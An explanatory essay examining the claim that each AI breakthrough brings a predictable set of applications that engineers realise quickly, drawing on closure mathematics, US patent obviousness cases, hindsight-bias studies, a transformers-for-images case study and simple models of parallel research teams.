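# Capability closure: how quickly the obvious applications of an AI breakthrough are realised

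## What the claim says

Capability closure is the claim that each breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) brings a predictable set of applications within reach, that engineers realise those applications quickly, and that anything beyond them has to wait for another breakthrough. A breakthrough here is a new method or idea that makes possible tasks that routine work with earlier methods could not accomplish. People who forecast AI care whether the claim is true because it affects how they should interpret the things that AI systems still cannot do.

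"Capability closure" is not an established name for this claim. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses the term for everything that the combined parts of a software system can reach. No earlier published use of the name for the claim about breakthroughs has been found. The idea is older, and its closest match is a comment by Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to online debates on AI forecasting, under TsviBT's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). Nesov wrote that when a field acquires new "parts", people can find good experiments by intuition and tinkering. When no new parts have arrived for a while and people have tried many experiments, more tinkering is less likely to work, and progress needs deeper understanding. Nesov thus described a burst of progress and its exhaustion, but did not claim that the advances could be listed beforehand. Nesov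 saw "no reason to expect specific advancements", only more of them than usual for a few years.

### Some vocabulary

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training sets those numbers. The network produces an output, then a procedure measures the error and shifts each number slightly to reduce it, and this repeats over a great many examples. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers to questions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, and run in a loop in which it takes an action, receives the result and acts again.

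### Three parts

An obvious application is a use that a competent practitioner, knowing the breakthrough but not what came later, would list and expect to work with routine engineering. It may still be expensive or difficult to build. For example, as soon as a network could attach the label "dog" to a whole photograph (image classification), a practitioner could have named object detection (finding every dog in the photograph and drawing a box around each) as a target.

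The claim is that practitioners can list a breakthrough's obvious applications in advance, that engineers realise them quickly, and that anything not on the list needs a further breakthrough. Any of these parts could be false while the others are true. A breakthrough might be useful mainly for things nobody predicted. The list might be right but take forty years to work through. Or engineers might keep finding new uses indefinitely through small steps, without another breakthrough.

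The statement about limits also risks being circular. If people can relabel an application as non-obvious because it arrived late, no evidence could count against the claim. Testing it therefore requires a list of the obvious applications written before the results are known.

### Closure in mathematics

The closure of a set is everything one can reach from it by repeating a permitted step. If the set contains only the number 2 and the permitted step is addition, then 2 + 2 gives 4, 4 + 2 gives 6, and so on through the even numbers, never reaching 3. If the starting set also contains 3, addition reaches every whole number above 1, so one new element brings in infinitely many results.

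For AI, the starting set is the methods people know at a given time, and the permitted step is routine engineering: gathering data, training a familiar kind of network on it, connecting the result to existing software and fixing what breaks. A breakthrough corresponds to the number 3. The research group AI Impacts drew a similar boundary in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, where "current methods" means techniques already known, with no "qualitatively new ideas". The group added that it had not defined the term precisely, and nobody else seems to have either.

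If M is the set of known methods and C(M) is its closure, a breakthrough b adds whatever is in C(M ∪ {b}) but not in C(M). What b adds therefore depends on which methods are already known, as a worked example from Spera shows. A travel-booking program starts with the ability to interpret a customer's request and the ability to look up the customer's profile. Interpreting the request makes three searches possible, for flights, hotels and visa rules. The profile and the flight and hotel results together make price comparison possible, which in turn makes bookings possible, and after five rounds the program has twelve abilities. The last is a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote. Without the customer profile in the starting set, the process stops after one round, with four abilities and no bookings.

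So a single missing element can block most of a closure, and two elements that are useless separately can be productive together. Nobody can identify the obvious applications of a breakthrough from the breakthrough alone, because they depend on which other methods are already available. Such joint requirements are common, at least in software. Spera found them in 42.6 per cent of 900 records of tasks that involve several tools.

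Two properties of closure carry over directly. Enlarging the starting set never shrinks the closure, and taking the closure a second time adds nothing. The second property is the mathematical form of the statement about limits. The statement about speed has no mathematical counterpart, because a closure contains whatever one can eventually reach, whether that takes a month or a century.

### One step or many

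Closure resembles a better-known idea in research on innovation, the biologist Stuart Kauffman's "adjacent possible". *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes the adjacent possible as everything one step away from what actually exists, and adds that its boundaries grow as one explores them. Closure instead includes everything reachable in any number of steps. For example, starting from the number 2, one addition reaches 4, and one more reaches 6 or 8. The adjacent possible has moved outward, but the closure (the even numbers) has not changed. A series of applications in which each suggests the next may therefore feel like an expanding field and still come from a fixed set.

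*Towards a physics of evolution* presents a model in which a table of rules fixes which pairs of existing elements can produce a third. In one regime, the elements can produce nothing new after a few rounds, and their number settles at a finite value. In another, the number keeps growing. Capability closure assumes something like the first regime. If AI methods are in the second, the list of applications has no end, and it makes little sense to ask when engineers will have completed a given share of it.

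This literature offers some support for the statement about prediction. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) treats invention as the recombination of existing technologies, so forecasting means picking the groups most likely to combine. It finds in patent data that the contexts in which people write about two technologies grow more alike years before a patent records their combination. But a patented combination is not the same as a use that a practitioner would have expected to work, and this early signal covers only what people were already writing about.

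### What the set depends on

The closure of AI methods is less tidy than the even numbers, because neither the permitted step nor the supply of materials stays fixed.

The work that counts as routine changes over time. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) describes one way this happens. When people turn a combination of components into a single component, everything that uses it becomes easier to build, because innovators no longer have to assemble the parts. Software libraries do this constantly. A procedure that once took a specialist months can become one line of code, and an application that needed a research team last decade can become a student project.

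An application usually needs complementary inputs besides the method, such as data, computing power, equipment, regulatory approval and reorganised work, and these change over time. Suppose a known method could solve a task but needs a thousand times more computing power than anyone can afford. The task is outside the closure today, but it would come inside if the price of computing fell a thousandfold, without any new idea. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Tsvi, Abram argues for short timelines and makes a similar point about digital cameras, which keep improving as long as their electronic components do. The claim that applications outside the closure need a further breakthrough therefore holds only when complementary inputs are held constant.

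It can also be hard to say whether the starting set has grown. In the same dialogue Abram describes how language models changed between 2022 and 2024. A model that only learns to predict human text can at best match what people produce in quantity. Adding training on human ratings moves the ceiling to what people can recognise as good. Adding training on tasks with automatically checkable answers moves it again, towards whatever one can test. Abram counts these as two substantive changes of method. Tsvi doubts that such changes include the ideas that matter for general intelligence. On the definition above, each is a breakthrough if routine work with the earlier training could not have achieved the same tasks, which is a question about engineering and not about how deep the idea was. (A participant in their debate spoke of the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, the same notion applied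 to conclusions instead of applications.)

### How quickly is "quickly"?

An application is realised in three stages. The first demonstration is when somebody first shows that it works, usually in a paper or a test. The working product comes when people outside the developing team can rely on it. Widespread use comes when a stated share of potential users has adopted it. Research on diffusion, the spread of technologies through a population, mostly measures this last stage.

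The gaps between the stages can be long, and people disagree about why. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra discuss agents for jobs such as booking travel. Narayanan expects systems to learn to handle unusual cases, but thinks progress is limited because much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. Cotra asks whether better models might apply what they learn in areas where data is easy to collect to other areas. If Narayanan is right, each application faces its own delay between demonstration and product, whereas the transfer Cotra asks about would shorten the delay for many applications at once.

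Writers also differ over which stage counts. Kenneth Forbus, in a chapter for the OECD, reserves "revolution" for capabilities that are widely used and bring significant benefits, which excludes stunts and laboratory experiments. Someone who counts first demonstrations could look at the same decade and report a much earlier date.

The closure lag is the time from a breakthrough to the realisation of a stated share of its obvious applications, at a stated stage. Imagine a breakthrough with ten obvious applications and the following record, with invented figures:

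| Applications (of ten) that have reached the stage | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Working product | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Widespread use | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The closure lag for 80 per cent of the applications is at most two years if closure means a first demonstration, between five and ten if it means a working product, and more than ten if it means widespread use. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether closure was quick. Widespread use requires two thresholds, the share of applications and the share of potential users each must reach. For example, three applications in ten may have reached a tenth of their potential users, while none has reached half. First demonstration requires a pass mark, such as a minimum score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems), because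 a system that succeeds one time in five may not have demonstrated the application.

### Why forecasters care

Suppose that two years after the latest breakthrough, no AI system can do a certain task. Either the task needs a further breakthrough, or it is an obvious application that engineers have not got to yet. Suppose also that a forecaster thought these equally likely at the time of the breakthrough, and that nobody has made a further one since. If engineers typically realise 90 per cent of obvious applications within two years, an obvious application would still be missing only one time in ten, whereas a task that needs a further breakthrough would certainly be missing. The probability that the task needs a further breakthrough therefore rises from 50 to about 91 per cent. If engineers typically realise only 20 per cent in that time, an obvious application would be missing eight times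 in ten, so the same failure is very weak evidence and raises the probability only to about 56 per cent.

Forecasters often rely on a figure of this kind without stating it. In the exchange with TsviBT, Nesov said that the estimated chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) in the current wave of progress could start to fall after "a year or two without significant breakthroughs". That rule makes sense only if tinkering with the existing parts would have shown results by then. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models were recent, noted that language models had not yet had a major real-world impact, but acknowledged that people take time to find productive uses for a technology and are slow to adopt them.

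It also matters which stage an application has failed to reach. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives as one piece of evidence that "AI still struggles to run a business". This could mean that agents fail when somebody sets them the task under good conditions, in which case there has been no first demonstration, or only that few firms have handed over their management, in which case use is not yet widespread. Somebody has to show that an application works before it can be widely used, so a missing demonstration is the stronger sign that present methods lack something, provided that somebody competent has seriously tried.

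## Telling an obvious application from a further breakthrough

Suppose practitioners list twelve obvious applications of a breakthrough, and engineers realise seven within two years. A believer in capability closure could decide that the other five must need further ideas and remove them from the list, which changes the score to seven out of seven. This is the circularity mentioned earlier, and it can make any set of results appear to support capability closure.

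Hindsight can also bias the list in the opposite direction. Once people know that an application works, they tend to feel that it was bound to, so they credit the breakthrough with successes that nobody would have listed beforehand and forget the candidates that failed. Both errors come from writing the list with the results in view, so a fair test has to judge obviousness without considering when, or whether, the application arrived.

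### Ordinary skill

Patent law has the most developed test for obviousness, because a patent on something obvious would give one company a monopoly over work that any engineer in the field could do. In the United States, an invention cannot be patented if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before its effective filing date (usually the date of its first patent application). This person is a legal fiction, a competent engineer who knows the earlier publications and products (the "prior art") but has no special genius. Until the rule changed in 2013, the test used the date of the invention instead of the filing date.

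The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc* (2007), a dispute over car pedals. In older cars the accelerator pulls a cable, but a computer-controlled throttle needs an electronic sensor to report the pedal's position. Teleflex held rights to a patent on an adjustable pedal with the sensor mounted on a pivot that stays put when the driver adjusts the pedal. Adjustable pedals with a fixed pivot already existed, as did off-the-shelf sensors. An earlier patent had recommended putting the sensor on a fixed part of the pedal assembly to keep the wires from chafing. The appeals court still would not call the combination obvious, because it found nothing in the earlier designs that would have led an engineer with Teleflex's particular problem to combine these parts.

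The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the ordinary engineer is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can fit together parts that other people designed for other purposes. It also held that being "obvious to try" counts as evidence that something was obvious only if there was a design need or market pressure and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions. If an engineer works through those solutions and gets the expected success, the result is probably a product of ordinary skill rather than innovation.

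An application is obvious only if a practitioner would expect it to work, which matters as much as the short list of options. People wanted machines to translate languages for decades before any machine did it well, so wanting an application is almost no evidence that it is obvious.

The pedal case is also a small example of closure. Once computer-controlled throttles were clearly going to become standard, designers had good reason to adapt existing pedals, and the court noted that changing one component often requires modifying the others. It added that advances, once they are shared knowledge, "define a new threshold from which innovation starts once more".

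### Who the practitioner is

In the pedal case, the ordinary engineer had a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, and knew pedal control systems. Choosing the ordinary engineer is harder in machine learning, because the person who understands the method often knows nothing about the field where it is applied.

*Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc* (Lourie, 2026) considered whether an application of deep learning was obvious. Judge Lourie's opinion of 21 July, for the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, concerned two patents on software that checks the fit of clear plastic tooth aligners from photographs. One of the patents used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The Patent Office's appeal board had found it obvious by combining four earlier documents: a patent application for remote tooth alignment services, a clinic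 guide with a picture of an aligner in place, another application about checking teeth from mobile-phone images, and a research paper on a neural network for images.

The research paper counted even though it had been on a preprint server only since 28 April 2017, less than three months before the cut-off date in July 2017 (the opinion has 2027, evidently a misprint). The patent owner objected that its opponent's expert was a computer scientist with no experience in dentistry, but the court upheld the board's view that the expert did not need any.

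By this standard, a practitioner can apply a method in a new field within weeks. But a computer scientist would probably be overconfident and list many obvious dental applications, while a dentist might leave out most of what the method could do. Anyone testing capability closure has to decide beforehand whose list to use.

The cut-off date needs equal care, because something published in July can make an application obvious in August that was not obvious in June. Steptoe's *Federal Circuit Adds Hurdle to Reliance Upon Provisional Filing Dates* describes a third dispute between the same two companies, in which the court set aside a finding of obviousness on 10 August 2026. The issue was whether one earlier document counted from the date of its provisional application, a preliminary filing.

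### Outside signs

Courts can also look at what happened around an invention. The Supreme Court's list, from a 1966 case, includes commercial success, a long-felt but unsolved need, and the failure of others. These signs help because they rely less on a judge's sense of what looks easy and more on what people did.

These criteria don't all transfer well to AI. A long-felt need is nearly the same as lateness, so using it alone to excuse a late application is circular. An application may be late because competent teams had the breakthrough and still failed, or because nobody tried. Only the failures suggest that something else was missing. Failures from before the breakthrough show only that the breakthrough was useful.

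Pessimism published before the event is better evidence, because no one wrote it to explain the outcome. In a 1966 case about a battery, the prior art had warned against the kind of electrodes that the inventor, Adams, chose. The battery worked unexpectedly well, and the court held that it was not obvious. Lawyers say that such prior art "teaches away" from the invention. In the aligner case, by contrast, one of the earlier documents called deep learning "not preferred" but added that it could be used, and Lourie held that this was too mild to count as teaching away.

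### A different question: eligibility

Another recent ruling, *Recentive v. Fox*, does not settle the matter for machine learning, though it could easily be read that way. In that case, decided in April 2025, the Federal Circuit considered patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which programmes television stations show in which cities. It held that a patent is not eligible if it only applies generic machine learning to a new kind of data, without disclosing an improvement to the models.

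Patent eligibility is a separate test from obviousness. It concerns the kinds of thing that anyone may patent, and US courts exclude abstract ideas however surprising they are. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, Recentive's petition for rehearing argued that the judges had confused eligibility "with the distinct requirements of novelty and nonobviousness". The Federal Circuit refused a rehearing in July 2025. The Supreme Court declined to take the case that December, according to its docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (2025).

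The rule still stands. Mealey's *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (2026) reports a February ruling for Amazon against the owner of a machine-learning patent. On 7 July, two weeks before the obviousness ruling on tooth aligners, Lourie (2026) applied *Recentive* to one of the same patents in an earlier *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc* and held two of its claims ineligible. Brachmann's *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis* (2026) reports that in November the Supreme Court denied two more petitions about the eligibility of computer-related inventions.

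To find the aligner patent obvious, the judges needed dated documents showing what people knew by July 2017, but they needed no such evidence to find it ineligible. The owner argued that using deep learning to guide orthodontic treatment was not conventional when the patent issued, and Lourie answered that this was not the relevant question. An application could therefore surprise everyone in the field and still be ineligible. *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning*, a commentary by the law firm Sterne Kessler, adds that the court did not declare all machine-learning patents ineligible and that the July opinion does not bind later panels.

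These rulings are still somewhat useful for defining routine engineering. The judges treated repeated training, updating a model as data change, and training it on a particular collection of images (here more than a thousand pictures of teeth) as inherent to machine learning, and few engineers would disagree.

### Why hindsight is hard to remove

Judges have already seen an invention when they decide whether it was obvious. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of how likely it was. Participants read a short account of a real but obscure episode, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some of them had also read that a particular outcome had happened. Participants who did not know the result gave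 a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57 per cent. When Fischhoff asked people who had been given an outcome to answer as they would have done without knowing it, they still rated it as more likely than the uninformed group did.

Gregory Mandel, a law professor, tested hindsight bias in judgments about patents in *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006). Mock jurors read about an inventor's problem and the technology available at the time. In one scenario, about teaching people to throw different baseball pitches, 24 per cent of those who had not seen the inventor's solution thought that a solution would have been obvious, compared with 76 per cent of those who had seen it. Warning jurors about hindsight made no significant difference.

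The comparison is imperfect because jurors without the solution had to say whether some solution was obvious, whereas the others could look at a particular one and find it simple. Mock jurors are also not engineers, and experts might do better. But the gap is very large, and a researcher today who says that some use of a 2017 method "was obviously going to work" is in the same position as the jurors who had seen the solution. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the danger of hindsight in the pedal case and told courts to be cautious, but refused to impose rigid rules against it. Mandel's results suggest that caution does little to prevent it. Collecting the judgements before anyone knows the outcome is a better protection.

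### Discoveries made twice

Another possible sign that a result was obvious is that several people reached it independently at about the same time. The ingredients may have been already available, so that someone was bound to combine them. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), by the sociologist Robert Merton, reported on 264 multiple discoveries he had studied with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 involved two people or groups, 51 involved three, and two involved nine.

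Merton thought that discoveries were normally "multiples", made independently by more than one person, and that many discoveries with a single author would have become multiples if others had not stopped work on hearing the news. He may well be right, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because a discovery made by only one person is then treated as one that others would also have made.

A larger problem is that hard discoveries are also made more than once. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, but nobody thinks a competent contemporary would have listed either as routine work. If ten people attempt a problem and each independently has a one in ten chance of solving it, then given that at least one succeeds, the chance that two or more do is about 41 per cent. If a thousand people attempt a much harder problem, each with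 a one in a thousand chance, the figure is almost the same, at 42 per cent.

How often a result is duplicated depends on how many people are trying as well as on how easy the problem is. Many people in AI research try the same things, so duplicates there are weak evidence that a result was obvious, though they do show that it was within reach of the field as a whole. Two small teams finding the same use for a new method, with few others looking, would be stronger evidence.

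### Small inventions and real applications

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr drew a distinction close to the one between breakthroughs and obvious applications. A macroinvention is a radical new idea without clear precedent, and a microinvention is a small step that improves or adapts a technique already in use. Mokyr thought microinventions come from deliberate search and respond to prices and incentives, whereas macroinventions are much harder to explain that way. Most macroinventions would come to nothing without microinventions to make them usable, and microinventions eventually run into diminishing returns unless a new macroinvention arrives.

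That is close to capability closure, applied to the whole history of technology. But it does not give a test for which applications are obvious, because historians sort inventions into the two classes after the fact, and a microinvention can be small without being obvious. For example, an adaptation that looks like a detail in a history book may have taken a clever engineer ten years.

*Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods which do well on standard benchmarks continue to fall short in real applications, and that closing the gap takes research of its own. Labelling land cover in satellite pictures and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, but someone mapping land needs a method efficient enough to run over huge areas, while an ecologist needs to know how uncertain each identification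 is. Engineers can also greatly overestimate how well a system will do in a new region if they pick test examples at random from the same regions as the training data.

If every application needs its own research, there may be hardly any routine applications to list, and some evidence suggests this. For instance, researchers developed Fourier neural operators to solve equations of fluid flow, and others later used them to sharpen climate data and predict the properties of materials. Work on one application produced a method that was useful for others, so applications can lead to breakthroughs as well as follow from them.

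Rolnick and colleagues also note in the same paper that in many remote sensing problems a simple random forest, an older method that combines the answers of many decision trees, works better than the vision transformer, a celebrated neural network for images. A practitioner who listed those problems as obvious applications of the vision transformer would have been wrong. But the problems did not have to wait for another breakthrough, since the older method already handled them better, so this evidence is less damaging than it appears. The paper argues for a kind of research and is not a survey, so it gives no estimate of how often an application needs a new method. It does establish that success on a benchmark should not be treated as proof of a working product.

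Rolnick and colleagues also report that reviewers of applied papers surprisingly often object that if a method works so well, someone must have done it before, which is an example of hindsight.

### A procedure

Circularity can mostly be avoided if people who understand a breakthrough list candidate applications soon after it, before the results are known, and publish the list with its date. Each entry states the task, the stage it has to reach, a pass mark, a deadline, and the complementary inputs assumed to be available. "Medical images" would be too vague, but an entry could be "a first demonstration, within two years and on public data, of a network that finds fractures in X-rays as reliably as a radiologist". The list should include some candidates that its writers think unlikely, because a list of safe bets would not test whether anyone can tell likely applications from unlikely ones.

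Judges who had no part in the breakthrough or the list then each privately estimate the probability that routine engineering with known methods would be enough for each entry. Some should know the method and others the field of application, given the dispute over the dental expert and the objection from Rolnick and colleagues. They should leave the deadline out of their estimates, because capability closure is partly the claim that whether routine work can do something predicts how soon somebody does it. An organiser might call an application obvious if the median estimate is at least 70 per cent. That figure is arbitrary, but the organiser has to fix it at the start.

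When the deadline comes, other people score the entries without seeing the estimates. An obvious application that misses its deadline stays on the list and counts against the claim, whatever the cause turns out to be. The only exception is an entry whose stated complementary inputs were never supplied, such as data that a hospital promised and then withheld.

The claim that every non-obvious application needs a further breakthrough has to be checked separately, using applications that arrived although nobody had listed them or the judges had rated them low. One could give engineers the goal and the methods known at the original date, and see whether they achieve it without learning the actual solution. This is Mandel's experiment with engineers instead of jurors. It is expensive, and it becomes difficult once everyone in the field has heard of the solution. A cheaper way is to have judges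 compare the finished method with earlier publications and mark anything new in it, though hindsight may still influence them.

Some of these applications will turn out to have needed only routine engineering and no further idea, although hardly anyone expected them to work. They were not obvious, because no competent practitioner would have counted on them. Such cases are direct evidence against capability closure, but they are also the easiest to relabel as breakthroughs.

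### Were transformers for images obvious?

The transformer is a neural network that compares every element of its input with every other element. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for translating text, where the elements are words or parts of words. It later became a leading method for images too, though whether that was an obvious application is debatable.

No panel of judges rated the idea in 2017, so the list of obvious applications has to come from documents written at the time. The best of these is the original paper, "Attention Is All You Need", in which Vaswani and colleagues announced plans to extend the transformer to images, audio and video, and to restrict the comparisons so that it could handle such large inputs. Images were therefore on the list from the start, although the inventors were not independent judges of their own invention.

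The main obstacle, also stated in the plan, was the number of comparisons an image requires. A photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 pixels, and comparing each with every other takes about 2.5 billion comparisons. Engineers had a few familiar ways to reduce this number. They could compare only nearby pixels, shrink the picture, or cut it into square tiles and treat each tile as a word. With tiles 16 pixels wide, the same photograph becomes 196 elements and needs about 38,000 comparisons. This fits what the Supreme Court meant by "obvious to try", which is a known problem with a handful of known options. Within a year, Parmar and colleagues had used restricted comparisons to generate small images with a transformer. The entry "a transformer generates images" therefore looks like an obvious application at the stage of first demonstration, and it came quickly.

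The harder entry is "a transformer beats the best existing networks at labelling photographs". The best networks were convolutional, which means they pass small filters across the picture and so have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. A plain transformer has to learn this from examples. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy and colleagues) reached the goal, but not until about three years after the transformer appeared. It used an almost unmodified transformer on pictures split into 16-pixel tiles. The transformer scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images, but overtook them when trained on up to 300 million.

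By the middle of 2017, researchers at Google had already trained a convolutional network on 300 million labelled images, so at least one company had the data it needed. This makes it hard for a defender of capability closure to argue that the data were a missing complementary input. It is also hard to call the tiles a further idea, because cutting up a picture was a familiar technique, and Cordonnier and colleagues had already tried a transformer-like network with tiles two pixels wide.

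The expectation of success seems to have been missing. Someone who tried the plain version on the usual 1.3 million images would have seen it lose to convolutional networks, and would have had a sensible reason to stop. We can't be certain without estimates from 2017, but beating convolutional networks was probably not an obvious application, and probably didn't need much of a new idea either. If so, it counts against the claim that anything off the list must wait for another breakthrough. A critic with a narrower definition of routine work would call it a small breakthrough, and where forecasters draw that line affects how many breakthroughs they count. The answer also depends on the kind of image. On satellite images, the transformer would in many cases still have fallen short of the pass mark seven years after its invention, because of the random forests that Rolnick and colleagues mention.

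## How fast obvious applications should appear in theory

Transformers generated small images within a year of their invention, but took about three years to beat the best older networks at labelling photographs. Whether three years is slow depends on how long an application takes when it needs only routine work. A simple model of teams working in parallel gives a rough estimate of that time, and relaxing the model's assumptions shows what could make applications take much longer.

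### Teams working in parallel

Suppose a breakthrough has m obvious applications, n teams work independently on each, and each team succeeds at a constant rate of h per year. A team working alone would take 1/h years on average, or five years if h is 0.2. With n teams the combined rate is nh, so the average wait for a given application is 1/(nh) years.

The whole list takes longer. While all m applications are unfinished, successes arrive at a rate of mnh, so the first takes 1/(mnh) years on average. The next takes 1/((m − 1)nh), and so on down to the last, which takes 1/(nh) on its own. The average time to finish the list is the sum of these waits:

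(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m) / (nh)

With 20 applications, five teams on each and h = 0.2, an application takes one year on average. Ten are finished after 0.67 years, 18 after 2.1 years and all 20 after 3.6 years. The last two add 1.5 years, although they are no harder than the rest and finish last only by chance.

Doubling the number of teams on each application halves all these times. Doubling the length of the list, with five teams still on each application, raises the time to finish it only from 3.6 to 4.3 years. So if obvious applications are equally easy and equally well staffed, most of them should appear quickly, with a few stragglers. One straggler is weak evidence that something other than chance is delaying it, since in this example about one list in twenty would still have an application missing after six years.

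The model also assumes that a team's chance of success next year does not depend on how long it has been failing. That is odd for engineering, where people learn from failure, but something like it has held in mathematics. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) found that most conjectures in its database roughly fitted a constant chance of being proved of about 1 per cent a year. The estimate assumes that the number of mathematicians, their ability and their technology stay the same, so it would not apply while their tools are improving quickly.

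*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found a different pattern in 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, 385 of them in AI. It counted a record whenever a solution beat the previous best, and measured time in attempts instead of years. Records came in bursts separated by long stalls, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait tended to be. This casts doubt on the constant rate, but it doesn't directly test how fast new applications appear, because most records improve a score on a task that people could already do to some extent.

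Yin and Wang explain the bursts with a model in which each attempt either replaces every component of a solution at random or tries to improve one component of the current best solution. Once an improvement succeeds, the search moves to another component, where gains are easier, so one success makes the next more likely. In this model, increasing the number of attempts from a thousand to a million multiplies the number of records by about 500. The number of records would grow 1,000-fold if every attempt had the same chance of setting one, and would only double if attempts were independent draws from a fixed distribution.

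This resembles capability closure in that a breakthrough is followed by a run of easy gains. But the model's main predictions hold even if no attempt is ever radical, so bursts and stalls in benchmark records do not show that only a breakthrough can end a stall. The model also has infinitely many components to improve, so there is no finite list of them to complete.

### Where the assumptions fail

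Stalls can also appear when every task has a constant rate, if some tasks are harder than others. A task that is still undone after a long time is probably a hard one, so it will probably stay undone for even longer.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, demonstrated a similar effect with language models that made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The results for individual problems fitted this formula. The average success rate across the problems improved much more slowly because a small number of problems had extremely low success rates. It followed a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts removes about the same fraction of the remaining shortfall.

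In the example with 20 applications, suppose two are ten times harder than the others. The tenth success then comes after about nine months instead of eight, so early progress looks almost the same, but finishing the list takes about 15 years instead of 3.6. The hard applications are a tenth of the list, but after three years they make up about 60 per cent of the applications still missing.

Teams may also neglect some applications because nobody expects to gain from them, and an application with no teams never arrives. The example used 100 teams, five on each application. If nine teams instead pursue each of ten popular applications and only one pursues each of the others, the popular ones are all finished in about 1.6 years on average. The neglected ones are all finished in about 14.6 years, even though they are just as easy and the total number of teams has not changed.

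A missing input can delay everything that depends on it, no matter how many teams are waiting. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, give the example of sharing video over the internet when connections carried 14.4 kilobits per second. At that speed, a one-minute clip encoded at one megabit per second takes about 70 minutes to download. If all 20 applications need an input that arrives three years after the breakthrough, the average wait for an application rises from one year to four, and doubling the teams only reduces it to three and a half. The learning inside real organisations that Narayanan described in Asterisk may be such an input, since extra laboratory teams can't supply it.

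Reliability thresholds cause a different sort of delay. Suppose a job has 20 steps, an AI agent completes each correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. If mistakes are independent, the agent finishes the job only 36 per cent of the time. If customers will pay only for an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of jobs, it has to complete each step correctly about 99.5 per cent of the time, so the error rate per step has to fall almost tenfold. If that rate halves every year, this takes a little over three years. During that time the number of working products would stay at zero despite steady technical progress, and then several similar products might arrive together. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes would reach the threshold sooner.

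People copy each other, so a constant rate is wrong for widespread use from the start. In the usual marketing model, a non-user becomes more likely to adopt a product as more people do, so adoption begins slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

### Uses that combine methods

So far the list of applications has been fixed. How long it really is depends on how many methods an application may combine.

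Suppose there are 1,000 problems and 100 older methods. A new method has 1,000 direct applications, one per problem. Pairing it with one older method adds 100,000 candidates, and combining it with two adds almost five million. A field that tests 10,000 candidates a year would get through the direct applications in about five weeks, but would need ten years for the pairings and almost 500 years for the combinations with two older methods.

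Practitioners use judgement to choose which candidates to test. If they can reject 99 of every 100 pairings on sight, they have 1,000 left, and the search takes five weeks again. The speed of closure therefore depends on the same judgement that makes an application obvious. A pairing that would work, but looks no more promising than thousands that wouldn't, could go untried for years even though it needs no new idea. Using a transformer to label photographs may have been such a case.

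The economist Martin Weitzman based a theory of growth on combinations of this kind. In Weitzman (1998), *Recombinant Growth*, researchers produce new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Each success can then be combined with other ideas. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, illustrates the theory with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of pairs work, the first round adds 49 ideas and the second adds another 61, because the new ideas can also form pairs. A few rounds later, there are more than 150 million untried pairs. If each test costs a million dollars, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests.

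From that point on, the research budget limits progress and the number of ideas hardly matters. Weitzman's main conclusion was that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn the many potential ideas into usable ones. If this applies to AI, then even in a busy field a possible application may be missing because nobody has got round to building it.

In this theory, each success adds further candidates, so the list of applications never ends as long as a constant share of pairs work. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) argue that a similar process explains the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people combine and modify existing goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and this long period of slow change is certain to end in a sudden takeoff. If they are right, a burst of new applications can happen without a breakthrough.

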